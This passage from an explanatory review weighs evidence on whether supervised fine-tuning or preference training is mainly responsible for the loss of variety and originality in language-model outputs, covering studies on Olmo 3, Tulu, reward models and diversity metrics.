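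The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using it directly at β = 0.1 would give γ = 6.7, enough to turn 60/40 into 94/6. For an answer of 200 tokens, the weight on the whole answer is 200 times smaller, and γ is about 1.03. The bias can still matter: if one of two equally good answers of that length has an average log-probability 0.2 higher per token, the bias roughly triples its odds. The data therefore support the direction of the effect but don't establish the drastic sharpening that γ = 6.7 would imply. The likelier of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer, and raters may have rewarded it for that.

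### Asking for several answers at once

The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of a single joke, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes. With the "Without a goodbye" opening, the method produced stories about a friend's curt email announcing a move to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

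Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised a measure based on sentence embeddings to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

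For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, as scored by another AI model, and lowered it more in smaller models. Versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns did not lower quality in the larger models.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93% within 100 answers when simply asked for all of them, but 87% when also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one point.

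*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps explain why lists work. When GPT-4o had to give one toss of a fair coin per reply, the results were off by 0.45, on a scale where 0.5 would mean the same side every time. When it gave two tosses per reply, heads and tails came out even. The paper attributes this to the model counting out a balanced list instead of sampling. Weaker models may not be able to do this. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), asking for lists generally helped but made the smallest Llama model worse.

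Much of the variety is therefore still in the model. After DPO, poems that the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu wrote from the new prompt kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter under direct prompting. But users have to know to ask for this variety, and those who simply request a story will still get a character named Elara. Training can also damage the abilities such prompts rely on. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. The models gradually lost the ability to take the other side even when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side.

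### How much of this happens in practice

The optimum describes a model that can represent any distribution and trains until its objective can't improve further, but real runs stop earlier. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model on ordinary user requests, the effect was mild. The average number of distinctly different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, both well within the margin of error, and the wording became more varied. Only the embedding-based measure of diversity fell clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.19. Their own method raised the number of different answers to as much as 4.62 but did not improve the embedding measure.

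Stopping early limits how far a model moves, but it doesn't change the direction. Dierking and colleagues found that the trained side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker penalty. But every training pair in their main experiments favored the same side, so the results show how one-sided training affects a model, not what happens with a 60/40 split.

A developer can also raise β. At β = 1 the model would reproduce the raters' split, but it would also keep giving some bad answers. Suppose the SFT model misreads a request one time in five, and raters prefer the proper answer nine times out of ten. The optimal model practically never misreads the request at β = 0.1, but still does so 2.7% of the time at β = 1. Raising β also doesn't change the odds between two answers with equal rewards, which stay as they were in the SFT model.

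Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the penalty in two. A KL penalty is the sum of an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and a cross-entropy term, which rewards it for writing what the reference model would find likely. They give the entropy term its own weight, α (no relation to the α of typicality bias), and leave β on the other. The optimum becomes

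$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β recovers standard training. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the story that 60% prefer gets 88% of the probability instead of 98%. Raising β to 0.2 in standard training would have the same effect if the two stories started out equally likely. But raising α alone also reduces imbalances in the reference model, such as a habit of naming every doctor Amelia.

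Unfortunately, it also flattens the reference model's good habits. In the example of the misread request, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 leaves almost 9% of responses with the misreading, three times as many as standard training with β = 1. Slocum and colleagues got their best results from intermediate values of α, well short of proportional representation, perhaps because of noise in the preference data.

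The tests used versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. On chat requests, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at a raised temperature on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat every alternative sampling method on six of the nine. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it beat DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. The model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers also matched its accuracy more closely. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because a model with only a few attempts should use them on its most likely solution. Soft Preference Learning also lost quality on chat requests as diversity rose, though more slowly than when diversity was increased by raising the temperature.

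Slocum and colleagues print two sample stories for the method, one about a Dr. Alanna and the other about a Dr. Emma Hughes. Both characters are still women doctors distraught over a sick relative, and the second story digresses to an estranged brother in a sentence that barely makes sense. Two stories are weak evidence, but an entropy term rewards any change in wording, and changing a name is an easy way to earn that reward.

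Dierking and colleagues avoid that problem by letting the developer specify the mix, for example how often each view on inequality should appear. Training then maximizes reward while holding the model close to those shares, with another model classifying which view an answer expresses. In their experiments, this raised reward on one value dimension while bringing the mix on another closer to its target. But someone has to choose the categories and the shares, and the usual optimum still applies within each category, so a model could express all four views on inequality in the specified shares and still argue for each the same way every time.

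## At which stage of training variety is lost

A chat model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference training, so its repetitive answers could come from either stage or from the base model. The most direct way to find out which is to compare copies of one model saved after each stage, but not every early study did this.

### Why preference training took the blame

In an often-cited paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained with RLHF to models that had only been through SFT. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han recount in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, on measures of wording and meaning. However, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity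 on general instruction following. This result gets less attention. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, cite only the finding on summaries.

A comparison that starts from an SFT model can only show how RLHF changes variety. It wouldn't show whether SFT had already removed most of the base model's variety.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at every training stage in a controlled series of models. They distinguished diversity in the model's predictions of the next token from diversity in its finished answers. A model may assign similar probabilities to "glad" and "happy" in every sentence and still tell the same story each time. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity differently, so even this early study did not support attributing all of the loss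 to a single stage. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless list it among the papers that trace collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) still describes the loss of diversity as "widely attributed to RLHF".

Research on reasoning suggests that variety is lost during SFT instead. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that during SFT a model becomes more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Its attempts converge on one line of reasoning and one final answer, so when the first attempt is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this.

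### One base model, three training paths

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three paths:

- Think reasons before it answers. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs comes next, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
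- Instruct answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, and its DPO set has about 260,000 pairs.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the base model to verifiable rewards.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including news summaries, school mathematics, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. For Think, the researchers removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

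| | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity much less in Think than in Instruct, yet the two models ended up about equally uniform. After SFT, Think had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Instruct still had 62%, and DPO removed more than a third of it. How much variety preference training removes therefore depends on how much the earlier training left. Skipping DPO would presumably have preserved far more variety in Instruct than in Think.

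Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the data. Two related teachers give a narrow range of answers, and a model that imitates them learns that range. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) similarly found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can preserve more of a model's variety. But the number of teachers isn't the only difference between the two paths. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, so its diversity first fell by 62% and then recovered by 24 percentage points. Broader sources may explain the recovery, but so may a second round of training on different material, or dropping the reasoning traces. The DPO pairs also differ between the two paths.

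Instruct's average loss of 23% at DPO is misleading for anyone interested in stories or opinions. According to the results for individual tasks, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity on one set of news summaries and 63% on a task that asks what a program will output. It removed only 9% on stories, 11% on contested topics, and between 2% and 16% on three sets of general requests. SFT had already taken between 47% and 65% on all of those open-ended tasks. For stories, the embedding distances were:

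| | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, was 6.9 for the base model's 16 stories and about 2.6 for those of either finished model. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety may have had no creative worth.

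The RL-Zero models probably stayed varied, at 93%, in large part because training changed them so little. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and their stories did no better than the base model's. Their variety is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making its output much less varied. Because their rewards came from automatic checks, the results also don't show what reinforcement learning on preferences would have done.

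Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers uniform. They blocked the reasoning and report that diversity did not recover. In their own results for summaries of Reddit posts, however, the embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Blocking the reasoning also made news summaries much worse, so the extra variety may have come mostly from bad summaries.

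### How much of the loss was error

A model that gets half its sums wrong will look varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore took six tasks with checkable answers and calculated embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before, so any fall in distance among them is a real loss of variety.

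Narrowing accounted for 83% of the fall in variety on requests with strict format rules, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another.

In mathematics, the base model's correct answers already varied little. It solved the school problems in 8 or 9 of 16 attempts, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, equivalent to 1.7 different answers. The trained models succeeded in about 15 attempts, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. For programs, embeddings may miss important differences. A measure of program structure gives 0.53 for Think's correct solutions and 0.89 for the base model's, which suggests more narrowing, but the two figures come from different sets of problems.

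Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate error from narrowing in the tasks where a loss of variety would matter most.

### Similar answers before any preference training

Fortier and colleagues asked chat models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The last column shows how much the distance, defined as 1 minus this similarity, shrank at the DPO stage.

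| | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model | Fall in distance at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 15% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 33% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 32% |

Fortier and colleagues emphasize that similarity is already high after SFT and describe the later increases as modest. That description is fair for Olmo 3 but hard to apply to Tulu 3, where DPO removed about a third of the distance left after SFT.

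It's also unclear how uniform answers with a similarity of 0.79 are, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and the comparison includes neither base models nor people. The questions came from a set already known to draw similar answers from chat models, so the results don't represent requests in general. The comparison does establish that largely the same questions drew the most uniform answers at every stage, though DPO raised similarity overall.

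To see whether SFT creates these habits, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught the model a format, such as "Time is a ...". None of the 30 covered the five topics they tested or used the images they were looking for. The model still repeated certain images, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. The most common image for each topic appeared in an average of 39% of the metaphors on that topic.

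They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1% and 12%. When it used an implausible image, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't adopt the image at all.

The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. The claim that it can't introduce convergence is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. A full-scale SFT set has millions of examples, often written by a few teacher models, and could easily repeat a metaphor that often. The amplification is more striking than the researchers make it sound, because one example per topic, in a set of about a thousand, was enough to make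 the metaphors much more uniform. This fits the view of Karouzos and colleagues that the data matter a great deal.

The last experiments used base models with no fine-tuning. When the prompt only began a metaphor about time, Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of Olmo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief. When the prompt included three familiar sample metaphors, 82% of the continuations compared time to a river. With three less familiar samples, only 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images.

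A base model can therefore produce both the cliché and the alternatives, depending on the context. SFT makes the helpful assistant the default context, so the cliché becomes the usual answer. The evidence is compatible with saying either that SFT reveals a tendency the base model already had or that it causes a loss of variety. But it counts against the idea that uniform answers first appear when the model is trained on raters' preferences.

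### Whether the two studies conflict

Karouzos and colleagues report a substantial loss at DPO in Instruct, while Fortier and colleagues say that DPO adds little to the loss. Their findings differ mostly because they tested different tasks. DPO's largest effects in Instruct were on tasks such as summarizing news and predicting program output, which Fortier and colleagues did not test. On stories, contested topics and general requests, DPO removed between 5% and 32% of the diversity that Instruct still had after SFT, or 19% on average. Fortier and colleagues measured 15% for Olmo 3 at the same size. These results agree well, given that the two teams used different prompts, embedding models and temperatures (0.6 and 1.0).

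The findings are harder to reconcile on SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measure the loss of diversity relative to the base model, but the experiments with "Sure! Happy to help." show that a base model's diversity depends heavily on the prompt. If they had prompted the base model in the style of an assistant, its diversity might well have been lower, and SFT would have appeared to remove less. This uncertainty doesn't affect the estimate for DPO, which compares two models that both follow instructions.

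The two teams also partly disagree about remedies. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT examples from more sources, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied examples would solve the problem. But Karouzos and colleagues concede that their two main training paths ended at nearly the same level of variety, and that better data may only delay the loss. If so, preserving variety through SFT is of little use unless the preference step changes too.

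In an older family, Olmo 2, the stage that reduced variety most differed between two model sizes, so results from one model may not generalize. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations a model has at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The choice of preference method made little difference in another set of models, where DPO lowered the branching factor from the SFT model's 2.35 to 2.17 and PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, lowered it to 2.19.

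On this evidence, preference training contributes to the loss of variety in open-ended use but is usually not the main cause. It removed between 5% and a third of the variety that remained after SFT in these models, and much more on some narrower tasks.

### Varied examples and one-sided examples

If SFT removes so much, it could be because imitation always narrows a model, or because the examples were narrow. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with examples from large numbers of people. They measured how often two independent answers match:

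$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

In the question about income inequality, where people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% between four policies, two people agree with a probability of 0.375. Two answers from a model that chooses the first policy 99% of the time match with a probability of about 0.98. The ratio of the model's probability to the people's is 2.6. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

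They prove that the gap between people's answers, with distribution $p$, and a model's answers, with distribution $q$, has a limit:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q]}$$

SFT minimizes this KL divergence because it trains the model to assign high probability to the answers in the data. With enough examples and a good fit, the divergence approaches zero, and the diversity of the model's answers must approach that of people's answers. Preference training has no such guarantee. If raters split 60/40 and β is 0.1, its optimum is 98/2 no matter how many raters the developer hires. The guarantee for SFT is limited, because $C$ can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative when the divergence is 1 or more, as it easily can be for long answers.

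The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on real respondents' answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a survey question and a description of a demographic group. Three of the models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of human diversity on all three surveys. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to human diversity, but small amounts of data raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data brought it back down.

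Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test with people's solutions to programming problems. Two models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. These models had already been through chat training, so the results show that SFT can restore variety as well as remove it. The results can't show which stage had removed it, and the researchers did no preference training.

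At the other extreme, Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side only. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on topics left out of the training, such as work and family. DPO and RLHF pushed the models in the same direction. The models could take the other side on request for longer in free-form answers, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

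So imitation narrows a model when the examples are one-sided, and including people's ordinary disagreement in the examples can protect against that. Dierking and colleagues' results don't show which method narrows a model more from the same data. They ran SFT on three models, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1, and they caution that the amount of training isn't comparable across methods.

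### Separating the preference data from the method

Karouzos and colleagues write that no existing study separates the effects of the training method from those of the training data. Their own study doesn't either, because both the SFT examples and the preference pairs differ between Think and Instruct.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. It uses the same human-written teaching responses as examples for SFT and as preferred answers for DPO. Neither method generally increased the variety of teaching approaches much. SFT did so for essay feedback, but the model then used questions more often than humans did (in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of theirs), and its vocabulary became more repetitive. The training settings also differed between the two methods, and DPO had additional data in the form of rejected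 answers. A model wrote those answers, so the "preference" is always for human text over machine text and doesn't reflect a rater's choice.

A cleaner experiment would start from one SFT model and one set of pairs in which people had chosen between two answers. The researchers would train separate copies of the model in four ways:

1. DPO on the pairs.
2. RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same pairs.
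3. More SFT, using only the preferred answers.
4. DPO and RLHF on the same pairs, but with the choices shuffled at random.

If the third copy lost as much variety as the first two, the loss would come from the preferred answers, and learning from comparisons would not add to it. The shuffled pairs would test the methods without any preferences. Random choices give no answer a systematic advantage, so in theory the model should keep its original mix of answers, and any consistent loss would come from the training procedure or from fitting noise.

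The researchers would also need to vary how much the raters agree, since theory predicts that β matters most when they are divided. This would require many judgements on each pair. Flipping some labels at random would not be enough, because that adds noise across pairs without showing how raters split on any one pair.

Researchers would have to compare the copies at equal quality, or at an equal distance from the starting model. Otherwise the method that ran longest or had the highest learning rate would probably look the most harmful. Several runs of each kind would show how much of the difference is due to chance. To settle the dispute about base models, they would also need SFT examples written by many different people and a base model trained on text that predates chatbots, so that no earlier preference training could have shaped the starting point.

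## Whether creativity and surprise suffer

Suppose ten cafés each ask for a four-line poem about coffee for their menus. A base model writes ten strange poems, two of them gibberish, and readers rate them 4 out of 10 on average. A tuned model, one trained with SFT and usually preference training too, writes ten poems that each score 7, but all ten mention a warm cup, a rich aroma and the dawn. Every café gets a better poem, but someone who visits all ten reads almost the same poem each time.

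People use "creativity" to mean several things, and here they did not all change in the same direction. Quality is how good one poem is on its own, and it rose from 4 to 7. Originality is how far a poem departs from what others have already written, so a poem about coffee and dawn has little of it, even if its meter is good. Variety is how much the poems in the whole set differ from one another, and it fell.

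Surprise depends on what the reader expects. She may enjoy the aroma and the dawn in the first café description, but by the fourth she expects them. If she gives an image a probability of $p$ before she reads it, its surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An image with a probability of 0.8 carries 0.3 bits, and one with a probability of 0.04 carries 4.6 bits.

Raters don't see the other cafés' menus, so preference training could improve each poem while variety and surprise fall.

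### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three are Tulu 3 models, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The difference between the SFT and DPO versions best indicates what preference training does.

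In the simplest task, the models had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. Every model picked 7 most often, as people tend to, but the tuned models exaggerated this preference. Llama-Instruct picked 7 most of the time, and the tuned models' choices were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The SFT version was the least skewed of the four tuned models. When the models had to give ten numbers at once, the tuned ones most often gave ten different numbers, which a truly random list does about once in 650 tries.

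The games come closer to measuring surprise because they include an opponent that tries to predict the model. In rock paper scissors, a program looked up the probabilities the model gave to its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide and seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| | Perfectly random player | Base | SFT | DPO | Full Tulu | Llama-Instruct |
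|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

In rock paper scissors, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 6 points and DPO lowered them by another 10 to 13. In hide and seek, SFT lowered scores by 45 to 52 points and DPO by another 32 to 36. Preference training made these models substantially more predictable, and it accounted for a larger share of the total drop than it did in the Olmo 3 stories.

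The opponent in these games resembles a reader who already knows everything the model tends to write, but someone who asks for one poem doesn't know this. Choosing at random is also enough to win a game of hide and seek, while a poem has to be good as well as unpredictable.

West and Potts asked people to compare poems by three 70-billion-parameter models (base, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu), using five poems from each model on each of four topics. People saw random pairs and judged, in separate tasks, which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but it never wrote the one rated most pleasant, and it wrote the favorite on only one topic. One of its coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Tulu's opens with "Rich aroma fills the air".

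Readers' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This directly, if modestly, supports the optimization view, since a model trained on such choices would learn to write pleasant poems but would not be rewarded for original ones. Readers also mostly preferred the tuned models' poems, which is evidence in those models' favor.

Each contest was small, with 60 comparisons among 15 poems, so each poem appeared in about eight. Picking a single winner also favors a model whose poems vary in quality, because only one of its five has to be striking. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so readers liked its typical poem less than most of the others. The readers saw no poems by the SFT or DPO versions, so the results can't show which training stage made the poems pleasant and conventional.

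### Whether one model can stand in for many people

A model could give varied answers just by being erratic. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) examined whether a model can produce the variety found among people who think differently.

In one study, each model played 150 people, and each "person" was asked twice which color goes with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". The measure compares how much answers differ between people with how much one person's two answers differ, because if a model answers at random, the first difference is no larger than the second. The score is high only when individuals are fairly consistent and disagree with each other. Humans scored 15.82, and no model came near that.

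The preference-trained models scored 0.495 points lower than their comparison models. That difference is statistically clear but is only 3% of the human score.

The other task used questions about animals, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about politicians. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among humans, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and preference training was associated with a further drop of 0.079. Unlike people, the models didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals.

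Preference training therefore seems to explain little of the difference between these models and people. But the model pairs are imperfect. One compares a chat model with its base model, so it includes the effect of SFT, and others compare models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base. Two of the comparison models gave so many invalid answers about colors that the researchers dropped them from that task. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and four of the five preference-trained ones learned from AI preferences.

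### How alike the answers to real requests are

The best-known evidence on ordinary requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to build Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 requests that have many good answers. More than half of the requests in Infinity-Chat ask for creative content, and 15% ask for help with brainstorming.

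Each of 25 models answered 100 of these requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so a user who switches to another company's chatbot may not get very different answers. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

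Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody had established what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, though they say it is not a matched baseline. Any two people answering the same question would easily give answers more similar than that.

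Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers shared by Jiang's team, and another AI model, Claude Fable 5, judged which ideas were different. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When the researchers used embedding clusters instead of the AI's labels, the share above 0.8 was 32%. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the repetition is real, but the embedding scores exaggerate it.

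The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues describe the answers as falling into two groups in a two-dimensional plot, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of the answers they rechecked compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. They rightly present this as a correction, but it suggests less variety than two equally common images would. Their stronger point is that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor example of how models treat other subjects.

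People might write about rivers too. The image is ancient, and a model that repeats it may be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave a group of models and a group of people the same creativity tests. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even after the researchers accounted for similarities between the models and differences in how people and models structure their answers. Models tend to do well on such tests when each answer is scored by itself, so individual scores can miss this lack of variety. The result weakens the argument that people are just as repetitive, though the researchers caution that a few tests can't show whether this holds for creative work in general.

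Prompting models to be more original doesn't necessarily make them differ from each other. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar on an embedding-based measure and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a little more success with metaphors when they told models to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say. Among answers the AI labeler could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers the labeler couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

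All of this evidence comes from comparing finished models with each other or with people. It shows that chat models repeat themselves, but not that preference training causes the repetition.

### How reward models treat answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the reward models. They collected 25 judgements for each of 750 answers and 25 for each of 500 pairs, whereas most preference datasets have only a few per answer. This let them distinguish an answer that everybody finds decent from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

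Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores tracked human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality, and less closely still when raters disagreed. The researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that training then favors one for no good reason.

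The conclusion is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. If two stories have almost the same average rating, which one 25 raters prefer is mostly luck, and even a perfect reward model couldn't predict it. Excluding the clearly good and clearly bad answers also shrinks correlations. A better test would measure how far apart a reward model scores answers that people like equally. Small errors matter because, at β = 0.1, an undeserved gap of half a point makes one of two equally good stories about 150 times as likely as the other, if they were equally likely before fine-tuning.

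The dataset could be used to run that test and to check whether original answers are the ones that divide raters. There is a hint of this in the poems, since the base model's poems ranked low overall but one of them won a preference contest. An answer that divides raters would get a lower average rating even if a minority of readers preferred it to every other answer.

### Counting only the good answers

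Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for the other side in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety is worth little unless the answers are usable, so they measure it among outputs that meet a standard of quality. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages.

Part of the study used 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which specified the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors. Two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the test inputs. This needs neither embeddings nor an AI judge, and renaming a variable earns nothing. The simplest score is

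$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but the models produced so many more of them that their overall diversity was higher than that of both base and SFT models. Suppose each model writes 20 programs and is scored on the share that run and are distinct. If 5 of the base model's programs run and all 5 differ, it scores 25%. If 16 of the tuned model's programs run but only 8 differ, it scores 40%.

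Which model is more useful then depends on the number of attempts. With 200 attempts, the imaginary base model might produce 50 different programs, while the tuned one would stay at 8 if those were the only ones it could generate. The tuned model is better for someone who wants a handful of suggestions, but a publisher who can generate thousands of drafts and pay people to sort them might prefer the base model.

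For some comparisons, Shypula and colleagues used a score based on pairs of programs. As printed, the score counts a working program and a crashing one as different. A model that wrote the same working program in 10 of 20 attempts and crashed in the other 10 would score 0.53 out of 1, even though it produced only one distinct working program.

The formula for stories avoids that problem but raises another. It multiplies the quality of both stories by how much they differ:

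$$q_1 \times q_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.11. Two tuned-model stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.19, although they are much more alike. The score multiplies the two stories' qualities together, so doubling the quality of both outweighs a large loss of variety. On 100 creative-writing prompts, preference-tuned models again beat base and SFT models.

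GPT-4.1 mini, itself a tuned model, judged both the quality and the similarity of the stories. Schaeffer and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favored text that resembled their own. If GPT-4.1 mini favors the style that preference training produces, it would inflate the part of the score that decides the result. The programming results are better evidence because they don't depend on its judgments, but running without errors is a low standard and has little to do with whether a reader would enjoy a story.

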